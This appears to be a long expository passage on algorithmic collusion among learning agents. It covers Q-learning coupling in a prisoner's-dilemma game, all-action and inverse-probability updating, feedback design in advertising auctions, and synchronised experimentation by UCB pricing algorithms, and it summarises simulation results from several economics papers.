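The model's predictions are less accurate when g is low. At ε = 0.1, it allows a cooperative state for every g above about 1.105, and at g = 1.2 it predicts that agents in this state favor cooperation 86% of the time, but Conjeaud detected no coupling below g = 1.4. The threshold therefore seems better at ruling out cooperation than at predicting it.

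### Dependence on starting values

Geng and colleagues worked out which starting values lead to cooperation when exploration is very rare. Under that condition, the estimate for the favored action moves quickly, while the other estimate barely changes. Agents that start out favoring cooperation always reach the boundary rest point.

If the agents start by favoring defection, Q(D) moves quickly towards the value of mutual defection, which is 20 at γ = 0.9. If Q(C) started above 20, Q(D) falls until it equals Q(C) and the agents end up in the cooperative state; otherwise, they keep defecting.

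High starting estimates therefore lead to cooperation even if the agents initially prefer to defect. This matters for interpreting the main simulations, which started every estimate above the game's highest payoff. A designer may choose such values to encourage early experimentation, without intending to affect cooperation.

The two possible outcomes match the two clusters that Conjeaud found at g = 1.7, one with high estimates and one with low. In the smooth model, a given starting point always leads to the same outcome, but in the simulations, identical starting values could produce coupling in some runs and not in others.

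### Other learning rules

Rules other than epsilon-greedy Q-learning can also produce a boundary rest point. Banchio and Mantegazza's Theorem 2 covers a broader class of rules in which each estimate rises faster after a higher payoff and more slowly when it is already high. The rule must treat all actions alike, except that it may update some faster than others.

The theorem applies to two agents that use the same rule and start with the same estimates. For any prisoner's dilemma and any rule in this class, a boundary rest point exists for an open set of learning speeds, so it still exists if those speeds change slightly.

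In their proof, Banchio and Mantegazza look for learning speeds and a common estimate at which the motions on the two sides of the line cancel out. They show by a continuity argument that this must happen at some common estimate between the value of cooperating alone and the value of mutual cooperation. They then check that the estimates move towards the line there, and that slightly different speeds give the same result.

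The key quantity in this theorem is the relative learning rate, the share of an agent's total updating speed that goes to one action. For an epsilon-greedy agent, it is 1 − ε/2 for the favorite action and ε/2 for the other. The theorem does not determine how wide the range of suitable speeds is, how likely agents are to reach the rest point, or how much they cooperate there. Proposition 1 is much more informative for Q-learning in the investment game.

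In 2023, the pair presented a version of this work, *Adaptive Algorithms and Collusion via Coupling*, at a conference on economics and computation. The abstract describes the same mechanism and mentions a sufficient condition for coupling to disappear.

### What happens when the agents start apart

Proposition 1 depends on Alice and Bob always having identical estimates. Simulated agents' estimates differ as soon as one agent experiments alone.

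The difference between the agents' estimates then grows. Suppose both agents are at the boundary rest point for g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, and Alice starts to favor defection slightly before Bob. Defecting now earns her 3.71 on average, more than her estimate of 3.509, so her Q(D) rises further. Her preference for defection strengthens until Bob also switches and her payoff drops. The symmetric rest point therefore does not attract agents whose estimates differ even slightly.

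Without the symmetry assumption, the model has four estimates and four regions, one for each combination of favorite actions. Banchio and Mantegazza found that this larger system is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in starting values eventually lead to completely different paths. In one example, the distance between two paths grew by 20 orders of magnitude before it leveled off.

They also showed that the larger system has no rest point at which both agents are indifferent. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, their condition for holding both agents on the line requires estimates worth more than about 3.72 per period. No action earns that much on average, so the estimates fall until the agents leave the line.

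The agents still spend most of their time close to it. In the example Banchio and Mantegazza plotted, each agent's two estimates were within about 0.1 of each other more than 90% of the time. This supports using the symmetric formula as an approximation, but the evidence comes from simulated paths, and they have no proof that the formula gives the correct average for the chaotic system.

The closed-form time share also requires equal exploration rates, so Conjeaud had to rely on simulations to study agents that explore at different rates.

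### Small steps and long runs

Kurtz's theorem applies in the limit as learning steps shrink to zero, but real programs take finite steps. Xu and Zhao argue that the continuous-time model can misrepresent these programs. The model replaces each random update with an average, so two agents that start alike stay alike. In an actual run, a few unlucky draws can separate them or push both into mutual defection.

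As exploration becomes rarer, agents in the smooth model's cooperative state favor cooperation nearly all the time. This seems to contradict Xu and Zhao's proof that agents with a fixed learning rate mostly defect in the very long run.

Both can be true because they concern different lengths of time. The smooth model describes learning with tiny steps over a fixed period, during which chance cannot move the agents from one outcome to the other. With larger steps and unlimited time, even a very unlikely sequence of draws eventually occurs. The discount factor does not affect the smooth model's threshold, but it does affect how long cooperation survives over this longer period.

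Xu and Zhao's simulations suggest that the difference matters in practice. At an exploration rate of one in 100,000, they found no cooperation below about g = 1.6. At the same rate and g = 1.2, the smooth model has a cooperative state in which agents would favor cooperation more than 99.99% of the time, but the random process evidently does not stay near it.

Randomness can also help cooperation. Geng and colleagues simulated a stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Their agents started by defecting and updated after each batch of several rounds. Smaller batches made the updates noisier, and the agents switched to cooperation sooner. The rate of switching falls exponentially as batch size increases.

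### Earlier models of independent learners

*On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) credits Karl Tuyls and colleagues with deriving the first continuous-time limit for Q-learners, in 2003. Their agents used Boltzmann exploration, which changes action probabilities gradually, so the equations had no sudden jumps. The equations closely resemble the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

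*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) uses a similar derivation, dividing time into short intervals and shrinking the learning rate in proportion. Epsilon-greedy agents are harder to treat this way because their behavior switches abruptly.

Eduardo Gomes and Ryszard Kowalczyk in 2009, and Wunder, Littman and Babes in 2010, proposed equations that approximate the behavior of epsilon-greedy agents. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that the two approximations are inconsistent with each other. They add that Wunder and colleagues considered the points where behavior jumps, but used simulations instead of solving the equations there. Filippov's method provides a solution at these points for symmetric agents.

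A similar form of cooperation appeared earlier in economic models of aspiration-based learning, which Rajeeva Karandikar, Jonathan Bendor, Dilip Mookherjee, Debraj Ray and others developed in papers from 1998 to 2001. In these models, an agent has a target payoff and tends to repeat an action that meets it and to try something else after one that falls short. The models were meant to describe how people behave, while Banchio and Mantegazza started from algorithms that computer scientists had designed.

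### Agents that remember the last period

Two papers from 2026 examine when cooperation is stable among Q-learners with one period of memory. These agents can respond to each other's last action, so they can cooperate for a different reason.

Geng and colleagues treat both cases. They regard the memoryless boundary state as a product of too little exploration and biased estimates, since defection remains the better action throughout. With memory, they look for strategies under which each prescribed action really does maximize an agent's discounted payoff. "Win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates if the two agents acted alike in the last period, passes this test when exploration is rare and

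$$\gamma > \frac{c}{b-c}$$

In the investment game, this becomes γ > (2 − g)/(2g − 2). No discount factor satisfies it if g is 4/3 or less. The memoryless state can exist at any g between 1 and 2 if exploration is low enough, even if the agents place no value on the future.

A harsher strategy, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, needs γ > c/b when exploration is rare. Exploration makes it fragile, because a single defection leads both agents to defect. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, it is stable only for discount factors between about 0.13 and 0.77. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is stable for any discount factor above about 0.16, because it returns to cooperation after mutual defection.

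In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, agents with memory started out always defecting and later learned "win-stay, lose-shift". Always defecting was also stable in the equations, so the agents needed random fluctuations to leave it.

Meylahn and Schäfer ask which stable strategy agents play more often when they never stop exploring. For each strategy, they find the situation in which the values of the two actions are closest, since random errors are most likely to reverse the actions' ranking there. They predict that agents will play "win-stay, lose-shift" more often if its smallest gap is larger than the smallest gap for always defecting.

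In the investment game, dominance requires exactly twice the discount factor that Geng and colleagues require for stability at the same exploration rate. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, dominance requires about 0.31 and stability about 0.16. At g = 1.5, stability requires about 0.65, but dominance would require 1.31, which is impossible. Agents with a discount factor of 0.85 could therefore sustain cooperation for a while at g = 1.5, but should spend most of their time defecting.

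Meylahn and Schäfer tested their prediction on 13,680 combinations of settings, with ten starting points for each and 200 million periods per run. Its accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The prediction is a heuristic because it does not account for differences in the size of the fluctuations around each strategy.

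Outdated estimates remain a problem when agents have memory. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* includes a proof for epsilon-greedy agents that start by always defecting. While they defect, their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls. Their other estimates change only when they explore, so those estimates stay almost fixed if exploration is rare. Eventually, the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls below the estimate for cooperating, and the agents change strategy. The proof tracks the actual learning steps instead of a smooth approximation, but it relies on self-play, which ties the two agents' estimates together from the start.

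## Unequal learning speeds and missing counterfactual payoffs

An agent that rarely explores updates its estimate for its usual action much more often than its estimate for the alternative. With α = 0.05, each update cuts the weight of earlier payoffs by 5%, so it halves after 13 or 14 updates. At ε = 0.1, halving takes about 14 periods for the usual action and about 270 for the alternative. When Alice and Bob lapse into joint defection at g = 1.8, they usually stay there for only a few periods, so their estimates for cooperating barely change.

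Exploration has two effects in the smooth model. Alice's exploration rate sets her relative learning rates, and Bob's rate determines how closely his actions follow his preferences. The threshold for cooperation combines the two. Let ρ be the relative learning rate of an agent's favorite action. If ρ could vary independently of ε, the calculation behind Proposition 1 would show that a cooperative rest point requires

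$$(2\rho-1)(1-\varepsilon) > \frac{2-g}{g}$$

The factor 2ρ − 1 is the difference between Alice's two relative learning rates. The factor 1 − ε is how much more often Bob cooperates when he favors cooperation than when he favors defection. For an epsilon-greedy agent, ρ is 1 − ε/2, so both factors equal 1 − ε and the condition is the one in Proposition 1.

If the agent learns about both actions at the same speed, ρ is 1/2 and the left-hand side is zero, so there is no cooperative rest point at any g below 2. Cooperation can also fail when the speeds differ. At g = 1.8 and ε = 0.1, the rest point disappears once ρ falls to about 0.56, even if both agents still depart from their favorites in only 5% of periods. At g = 1.2, it disappears at about 0.87.

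### Equal rates and dominant strategies

Banchio and Mantegazza prove a general version of this result in their Theorem 3. In any game with a dominant-strategy equilibrium, an agent with equal relative learning rates for all its actions learns its dominant strategy, meaning that its estimate for that action eventually becomes and stays the highest. The agent may still try other actions at random.

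The theorem applies to the smooth approximation and to the same broad class of learning rules as Theorem 2. It allows any number of opponents, who may use other algorithms or settings. If the dominant action sometimes only ties with another action, the opponents must keep playing every combination of their actions with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise the agent might never face the cases in which the dominant action does better. This assumption is unnecessary if the action is strictly dominant, as defecting is in the investment game.

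The proof compares the dominant action with each other action in turn. The future-payoff term is the same in both updates, so it cancels. When the two estimates are equal, the dominant action's estimate grows faster because its payoff is higher, so the other estimate cannot overtake it. When the dominant action's estimate is behind, it catches up because, under these rules, a given payoff produces a more positive update when the current estimate is lower. The gap cannot level off above zero because the payoff advantage never disappears.

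Corollary 2 applies the theorem to agents that can compute counterfactual payoffs, which are what their other actions would have earned against the opponents' actual choices. These agents can use all-action updating, which makes the rates equal by revising every estimate in every period. With this updating, they learn the dominant strategy under the same assumptions.

Many pricing games have no dominant strategy, but economists can often simplify them by repeatedly removing dominated actions. They first remove an action that always earns less than some other action, then check whether this makes any remaining action dominated in the smaller game. Theorem 4 shows that agents with equal rates learn only actions that survive such a process. The result requires every agent to be epsilon-greedy and exploration to be rare enough not to change which action earns more against the opponents' favorites.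 The process in the theorem removes an action only if a single other action beats it, because these agents store no estimates for random mixtures of actions.

### A short proof for the investment game

The investment game doesn't need the smooth approximation. Suppose Alice uses all-action updating. Let M be the higher of her two estimates, and let r(C) and r(D) be what her actions would earn against Bob's latest choice. Her new estimates are

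$$Q'(C) = (1-\alpha)Q(C) + \alpha[r(C)+\gamma M]$$

$$Q'(D) = (1-\alpha)Q(D) + \alpha[r(D)+\gamma M]$$

Whatever Bob did, r(D) is higher than r(C) by 2 − g. Subtracting the first equation from the second therefore gives the new gap between defecting and cooperating:

$$\text{gap}' = (1-\alpha)\,\text{gap} + \alpha(2-g)$$

At g = 1.8, the gap tends to 0.2. Bob's behavior, the discount factor and the exploration rate do not appear in the formula, so none of them can keep cooperation ahead. Starting values can only delay defection's lead. If Alice began with estimates of 40 for cooperating and 15 for defecting, the largest initial advantage for cooperation in Banchio and Mantegazza's grid, defection would take the lead after 95 periods at α = 0.05.

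Alice's estimates can still be wrong, and her errors can move together with Bob's. If Bob switches from cooperating to defecting, both of her estimates will be too high for a while. But once the gap between them has reached 2 − g, the two errors are equal and cancel out when she compares the actions.

All-action updating would have ended cooperation quickly in the earlier three-period example. Alice already preferred defecting and would never have switched back. Bob's estimate for defecting started 0.05 below his estimate for cooperating and would have overtaken it after five updates. From then on, both would have defected, apart from random trials. Each would have learned which action pays more and earned about 2 dollars per period instead of about 3.6.

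### Two prices

In the market where two sellers charge either 0.5 or 2, the low price earns 0.25 more than the high one if the rival charges 2, and 0.625 more if the rival charges 0.5. With all-action updating, each period therefore moves the gap between the two estimates towards one of these values, and the low price's estimate becomes permanently higher.

Banchio and Mantegazza analyze this market for sellers that care only about current profit and never experiment. When each seller updates only its estimate for the price it charges, the relative learning rates are 1 for that price and 0 for the other, and the sellers can settle at either price. At the high price of 2, each seller's estimate for that price equals the shared profit of 1, and its estimate for the low price of 0.5 can be any value below 1. Because the sellers never try the low price, they don't learn that undercutting would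 earn 1.25.

Two sellers that start with the same very high estimates and always choose the same price will end up at the high price, 2. Their estimate for 2 falls towards 1 but never below it. Their estimate for 0.5 falls towards 0.625 each time they charge that price, so it eventually drops below 1 and they stop charging it.

With all-action updating, only one resting point remains, and the sellers reach it from any start. There, both charge 0.5 and estimate a payoff of 0.625 for the low price and zero for the high price. They cannot return to charging 2, because they see each period that a seller charging 2 would have sold nothing.

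### Pricing simulations with both kinds of updating

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) compares the two kinds of updating in a market with 100 possible prices. Two sellers with a cost of 2 per unit offer identical products. Buyers purchase one unit in total from the cheaper seller if the price is at most 10, and the sellers split the sale if their prices are equal. The Nash equilibrium prices are 2.03 and 2.13, just above cost.

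The sellers had no memory, cared only about current profit and always charged the price with the highest estimate. All starting estimates were between 10 and 20, above any possible profit, so the sellers tried many prices before settling. In 100 runs with all-action updating, every pair settled at a price of 2.13 within about 105 periods. With played-action-only updating, prices took up to 4,600 periods to settle. The median settled price was 8.34, and no pair settled below 5.06.

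In one run, both sellers settled on a price of 8.89, where each earned about 3.4 per period. If one had charged slightly less, it would have earned nearly 6.8. But a seller earns nothing from a price when its rival is cheaper, so early trials had lowered the sellers' estimates of what the other prices would earn, and neither seller tried those prices again.

This outcome differs from the cycle in the investment game because prices no longer change once the sellers stop experimenting. Banchio and Mantegazza treat it as the extreme case of the same problem, with relative learning rates of 0 and 1. They also use Theorem 4 to argue that epsilon-greedy sellers with equal learning rates must learn one of the two equilibrium prices in this market. This argument requires some exploration, because prices of 9 and 10 both earn nothing against a rival that always charges 3, and a seller can tell them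 apart only when the rival tries high prices.

Asker and colleagues prove a related result without the smooth approximation. If sellers with all-action updating care only about current profit, they can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. This holds for other demand functions and even for sellers that remember past prices. With played-action-only updating, sellers can settle at any price on the grid if their starting estimates favor it.

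The number of sellers and the weight they put on future profits also matter. The table gives median final prices.

| Sellers | Memory and future profits | All-action updating | Played-action-only updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | No | 2.13 | 8.39 |
| 3 | No | 2.13 | 2.84 |
| 5 | No | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 2 | Yes | 6.25 | 10.00 |
| 3 | Yes | 3.34 | 9.17 |

A single seller finds the monopoly price of 10 with either kind of updating, so updating only the played action works well when there is no rival. With two or three sellers, it leads to higher prices. With five memoryless sellers, most runs still end at the competitive price.

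In the last two rows, the sellers remember the previous period's prices and use a discount factor of 0.95. The price grid is coarser, with 25 prices, and the highest equilibrium price is 2.51. All-action updating no longer leads to equilibrium pricing, because a seller's price also determines which situation it faces next. The seller can calculate what a price cut would have earned today. But if it never cuts its price, it gets no new evidence about the situation that would follow a cut, so its estimate of future profits there can stay too low. This problem doesn't arise in Theorem 3, because memoryless agents attach the same future value to every action.

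### How much experimentation and economic knowledge help

Random experimentation is a weak substitute for all-action updating in this market. Asker and colleagues let the memoryless sellers experiment at a declining rate for 10,000 periods and then stop. When the rate was still 10% at the end of this phase, the median final price was 6.27. Even when it was still 40%, the median was 4.15, about twice the competitive price. Experimenting is also expensive for a seller in a real market.

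Asker and colleagues found that a little economic knowledge helped more. They told sellers only that buyers do not purchase more when the price rises. If a seller sold half a unit at a price of 6, it can conclude that it would have sold at most half a unit at 8, for a profit of at most 3. It then lowers any higher estimate of the profit at 8 to that limit. The same reasoning gives a minimum profit for lower prices that are still above cost. With this rule, memoryless sellers settled on prices between 2.03 and 3.84 at least ten times faster than without it, although they did not observe their rival's price.

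Asker and colleagues argue that most research uses played-action-only updating, even though real sellers would hardly ignore information about the prices they didn't charge. A shopkeeper who sees how much sells at one price, for example, draws conclusions about other prices. Asker and colleagues expect real pricing programs to fall somewhere between the two kinds of updating. If so, simulations with standard Q-learners probably overstate how easily memoryless programs would sustain high prices.

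### Larger steps for rarely played actions

An agent that cannot compute counterfactual payoffs can equalize its learning rates by taking larger steps when it updates rarely played actions. Banchio and Mantegazza describe a rule that divides the step by the probability of the action:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \frac{\alpha}{P(a)}\,[\,r-Q(a)\,]$$

In 2005, David Leslie and Edmund Collins proposed a correction for Q-learners in games that makes the average learning speed the same for every action. If an agent takes one action half as often as another, it moves its estimate for that action twice as far each time. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting and use it when some kinds of observations are missing more often than others.

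The agent needs to know only the probabilities with which it chooses its own actions. It doesn't need to observe its opponents or understand how payoffs arise. In the investment game, the average change in the gap between Alice's estimates is the same as with all-action updating, because Bob's choice in a given period is independent of her random draw.

The drawback is noise, because the step for a rarely chosen action can be very large. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the step for the usual action is about 0.053, but the step for the alternative is 1, so a single trial replaces everything the agent had learned about that action. With ε = 0.01, the step is 10, and a single trial would turn an estimate that was 1 too low into one that is 9 too high. The learning rate therefore has to be well below the probability of the rarest action, which makes learning slow. Theorem 3 does not remove this problem,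 since it describes the limit of very small steps.

Frequency-adjusted Q-learning, which Michael Kaisers and Karl Tuyls introduced in 2010, limits how far the adjustment can enlarge a step. This keeps the updates stable, but the learning rates remain unequal for actions the agent almost never takes. No adjustment helps an agent that never experiments, because it receives no payoffs from the alternative.

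### Feedback from the market operator

The operator of a market can supply the missing payoffs. Banchio and Mantegazza consider strategy-proof mechanisms, in which it is a dominant strategy for participants to report their true values. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always at least as good as any other bid. Learning agents may still fail to discover this, as when some advertisers in the keyword auctions learned to avoid each other's brands.

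The operator could tell every agent what all the others reported after each round. This would let each agent calculate its counterfactual payoffs, but it would also expose private information and could help the agents collude. Banchio and Mantegazza therefore look for the feedback that reveals the least while still letting each agent calculate the payoff from every report it could have made.

Their Theorem 5 shows that every strategy-proof mechanism has a feedback rule under which learning agents discover that they should report truthfully. The most private rule of this kind gives each agent a menu of the outcomes it could have obtained given the others' reports. The feedback needs to distinguish two sets of rival reports only if they lead to different menus, because then at least one of the agent's possible reports would produce different outcomes under the two sets.

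The result assumes that agents use the feedback to update all their estimates and that the operator sends each message privately. It also depends on Theorem 3's condition that rivals keep varying their reports. In a second-price auction against a rival that always bids 5, every bid above 5 leads to the same outcome, so a bidder cannot learn from feedback alone which of those bids equals its true value.

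### An auction with two advertising slots

Banchio and Mantegazza illustrate the menu with an auction for two advertising slots, one bringing 100 visitors and the other 80. The two highest bidders win. Both pay the highest losing bid for each of 80 visitors, and the winner of the better slot also pays the second-highest bid for each of the remaining 20.

Suppose four advertisers value a visitor at 8, 6, 5 and 3 and bid those amounts. The first gets 100 visitors, worth 800 to it, and pays 80 × 5 + 20 × 6 = 520, for a gain of 280. The second gets 80 visitors, worth 480 to it, and pays 80 × 5 = 400, for a gain of 80. The other two gain nothing.

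The advertiser with a value of 5 needs only the two winning bids, 6 and 8, to evaluate every bid it could have made:

| Its bid | Slot | Payment | Value of visitors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 6 and 8 | Second | 80 × 6 = 480 | 400 | −80 |
| Above 8 | First | 80 × 6 + 20 × 8 = 640 | 500 | −140 |

The winners also need two prices each. The advertiser in the first slot needs the bids of 6 and 5, and the one in the second slot needs 8 and 5. With 50 advertisers, each would still need only two of the other 49 bids.

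### The minimum bid to win

In an auction for a single item, the menu reduces to one number, the lowest bid that would have won. Google began reporting this number to bidders when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the best bid depends on the rivals' bids. Theorem 5 therefore does not cover Google's auctions, and the evidence that reporting the number increases competition there comes from simulations.

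*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates two memoryless Q-learners that both value the item at 1 and can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In second-price auctions, they learned to bid 0.95, the equilibrium bid. In first-price auctions, the final winning bid averaged only 0.24 across 1,000 runs. When the bidders were also told the lowest bid that would have won and used it to update all their estimates, they bid about 0.90 in first-price auctions.

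The low bids come from a cycle like the one in the investment game. If both bid 0.30, each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. One discovers that bidding 0.35 earns 0.65, and the other starts losing and eventually raises its bid too. Both now earn only 0.325, but their estimates for 0.30 still reflect the earlier, higher payoffs, so they try to return to it. With feedback, each learns that a bid of 0.30 would have lost every auction against 0.35. The estimate for 0.30 falls sharply, and the bidders stop returning to it.

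Second-price auctions avoid the problem even without feedback, because a winner pays the same however far it outbids its rival. In a first-price auction, the winner gains by lowering its bid to just above the rival's, which leads both bidders back to low bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by biasing exploration towards lower bids, and low bids then appeared in second-price auctions too.

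*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) reports that the low bids in first-price auctions depend on the parameters of the Q-values. Bids were much higher when a Q-learner faced an agent using Exp3, an algorithm that weights payoffs by the inverse of each action's probability. A market with varied bidding programs may therefore need less feedback than one where every bidder uses the same Q-learner.

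### Could feedback help agents punish each other?

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that feedback could backfire, because bidders might switch to programs that remember recent bids and learn to punish rivals for bidding too much or to take turns winning at low prices. Limiting the feedback to a menu offers little protection when there are only two bidders, because the lowest winning bid is then essentially the rival's bid.

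Such schemes are still possible when bids are hidden, because taking turns requires bidders to know only who won, which they can usually tell from their own results. Sellers that cannot see each other's prices can also end up charging high prices. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, found that keeping the same rival raised prices about as much when sellers could not see that rival's prices as when they could. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether punishment explains the high prices of Q-learners that do observe each other.

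Visibility may also increase collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) simulated sellers that change their prices at different times, and found more collusion when a program could detect and react to its rival's current price change. Memoryless sellers had more difficulty coordinating on high prices when they changed prices at independent times, so an operator might reduce coupling by randomizing the timing instead of revealing more information.

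The simulations by Asker and colleagues give some idea of how the benefits and risks of feedback compare. On the 25-price grid, the median price was 8.34 when sellers had no memory of past prices and updated only their estimate for the action they took. The median was 6.25 when sellers cared about future profits and used information about their rival both to remember past prices and to update all their estimates. Feedback would therefore have lowered prices in this market even if it led sellers to adopt more sophisticated programs. But when forward-looking sellers remembered past prices and still updated only the estimate for the action they took, the median rose to 10, the monopoly price. The effect of feedback therefore depends on how sellers choose to have their programs use it, which the operator does not decide.

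## Other sources of shared error: synchronised experiments and common payoff shocks

Alice and Bob draw their trials independently, and coupling links their errors only because both learn from the same action profiles. Sellers can also make the same errors for simpler reasons. If they run their price experiments in the same periods, neither observes what a lone price cut would earn. A random event that changes both sellers' profits at once, such as a slow week for the whole market, also pushes their estimates in the same direction, even when neither has changed its price.

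### Trials that coincide

Epsilon-greedy learners belong to a family of algorithms called multi-armed bandits, which choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Another member of the family, the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB), experiments without any random draws. In each period t, it computes an index for every action and takes the action with the highest one:

$$I(a) = \bar r(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n(a)}}$$

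The first term is the average payoff from the action so far, and n(a) is the number of times the agent has taken it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for actions the agent has rarely tried and grows slowly while the agent does not take them. The agent therefore returns to every action eventually, but its own history fully determines when it does so.

Two UCB agents that have the same history experiment in the same period. Suppose Alice and Bob both use UCB in the investment game at g = 1.8. Each starts by trying both actions once, and they happen to do so in opposite orders.

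| Periods | Alice | Bob | Each agent's average from cooperating and defecting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | cooperates, then defects | defects, then cooperates | 1.80 and 3.80 |
| 3–5 | defects | defects | 1.80 and 2.45 |
| 6–76 | cooperates | cooperates | 3.58 and 2.45 |
| 77 | defects | defects | 3.58 and 2.36 |

After period 2, both have earned 1.8 from cooperating and 3.8 from defecting, so their indices match from then on. In period 77, the bonus for defecting has grown enough for both to try it again. Because they try it together, each earns 2 instead of the 3.8 that a lone defector would earn, and both go back to cooperating.

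Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, proved a general version of this for two UCB sellers that choose between a high and a low price when demand has no random component. The sellers charge the same price as each other in every period from the third onward. The number of low-price periods grows at most logarithmically with the total number of periods, so their share falls to zero.

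Coupled epsilon-greedy agents learn from lone defections, which regularly end their cooperative phases. The UCB sellers in this theorem, however, see no lone price cut after the second period, so their records contain no evidence against the high price.

### When noise breaks the pattern

Random noise in profits can give the two sellers different histories and desynchronise their experiments. Hansen and colleagues tested this in a market where each seller has no costs and sells 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price. The equilibrium price is 0.40, and the price that maximises joint profit is 0.80. Each seller chose among 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00 without taking its rival's price into account.

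They added uniformly distributed noise to each seller's profit and varied its size. The noise ranged from -10 to 10 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1/10, and from -0.1 to 0.1 at a ratio of 10. For comparison, the equilibrium profit is 0.144 per period. They ran each setting 500 times for 2 million periods, using a version of UCB that also accounts for the variance of profits. The table shows median prices in the last 1,000 periods.

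| Signal-to-noise ratio | Two UCB sellers | Two epsilon-greedy sellers | One UCB seller and one that copies its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 1/2.5 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

The UCB sellers ended up near the equilibrium price when price trials were uninformative and near the monopoly price when trials were informative. The share of runs in which the two sellers' prices were within one cent of each other rose from 3% to 69%. The sellers stayed synchronised even when the noise was considerable. At a ratio of 1, the noise could be about seven times the equilibrium profit, and the median price was still 0.64.

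The last two columns support the explanation. Epsilon-greedy sellers, whose random trials do not coincide, priced competitively at every noise level. When one seller copied its rival's price in real time, every experiment coincided and prices were high throughout.

High prices were still a mistake for each seller. At a ratio of 10, the UCB sellers earned only 81% of what they could have earned against their rival's actual prices. Each seller's profit figures leave out the rival's price, which moves with the seller's own, so they suffer from omitted-variable bias.

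Hansen and colleagues also looked for the pattern in 2014 and 2015 price records for 830 Amazon products. The prices of the top two sellers tended to be either almost uncorrelated or almost perfectly correlated. Products with steadier demand, judged by how much the daily number of new reviews varied, had higher correlations and higher prices relative to other sellers.

This is weak evidence for synchronized experiments. The data do not include the sellers' algorithms, demand or costs. An earlier study had identified some of the sellers as using software that follows competitors' prices. The median correlation was 0.14 for pairs in which both sellers were in this group and 0.54 for pairs in which neither was. Price-following software therefore does not seem to explain the high correlations, but many of the other sellers may not have used learning software.

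### How much randomness prevents cooperation

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) compares bandit algorithms that keep different amounts of randomness. Its agents play a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs and rate each action by its average payoff over all past plays. Under the paper's definition, agents learn to cooperate if both rate cooperating above defecting in every period from some point on.

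They concluded that agents never learn to cooperate in this sense if their exploration rate is constant, sometimes do if their randomness fades, and always do if they use identical deterministic algorithms. The outcome depends on how often the agents' actions match. In the investment game, their condition for cooperating to have the better record is the one derived earlier, that p − q must exceed (2 − g)/g.

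The simplest case of fading randomness is an agent that chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commits to the action with the higher average. At g = 1.8, cooperating looks better to both agents if their random choices happen to match in more than about 56% of the rounds. The probability of this is about 13% after 100 rounds and about 1% after 400. If the agents' mistakes were independent, the probability that both make one would be below 2% after 100 rounds. Even independent coin flips therefore produce shared errors in a short experiment, because both agents' records depend on the same matches. Douglas and colleagues proved that the probability of a shared error falls exponentially as the experiment gets longer.

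More experimentation does not always help. In another version, the exploration rate starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed percentage each period. If it shrinks slowly, an agent that tries cooperating meets a cooperating opponent about a quarter of the time. At g = 1.8, cooperating then has an average payoff of 1.8 × 1.25 = 2.25. Both agents mostly defect, and their average payoff from defecting falls towards 2. Once it drops below 2.25, they switch to cooperating, and by then they experiment too rarely to discover the mistake. At g = 1.5, the average payoff from cooperating would be only 1.875, so they would keep defecting.

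The boundary between these outcomes is approximately g = 1.6. Douglas and colleagues point out that early competition leads to cooperation here, so a regulator that observed only the early periods could draw the wrong conclusion.

As in the UCB example, deterministic agents cooperate because they always act alike once their histories agree, so they only compare joint cooperation with joint defection. UCB agents still cooperate if they break ties at random, provided their exploration bonus is large enough, but they don't cooperate reliably if their settings differ. In 73,000 simulated games with random payoffs and unequal exploration bonuses, 41.3% ended in cooperation, as did 37.7% of 71,000 games in which one agent started up to 99 periods before the other. Small changes in the settings could reverse the outcome, with no obvious pattern.

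Randomness alone does not guarantee competition either. Douglas and colleagues describe two programs that cooperate with probability 0.99 in even periods and 0.51 in odd periods. Each makes its own random draws, but they follow the same schedule. Each program therefore meets a cooperator in 83% of the periods in which it cooperates and in 52% of those in which it defects. At g = 1.8, cooperating earns 3.29 on average and defecting 2.94, so cooperating looks better. Their general result for random algorithms therefore requires each agent's probabilities to converge.

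### Does this contradict spontaneous coupling?

Banchio and Mantegazza's agents explore at a constant rate and cooperate most of the time when g is high. Douglas and colleagues conclude that such agents always end up competing, and they say their findings on exploration challenge Banchio and Mantegazza. Different payoffs cannot explain the disagreement, because the investment game is one of the prisoner's dilemmas that Douglas and colleagues cover.

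Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of cooperation. Coupled agents regularly lapse into defection, so even if they cooperated in 94% of periods forever, they would not meet a definition of learning to cooperate that requires both agents to prefer cooperating in every period after some date.

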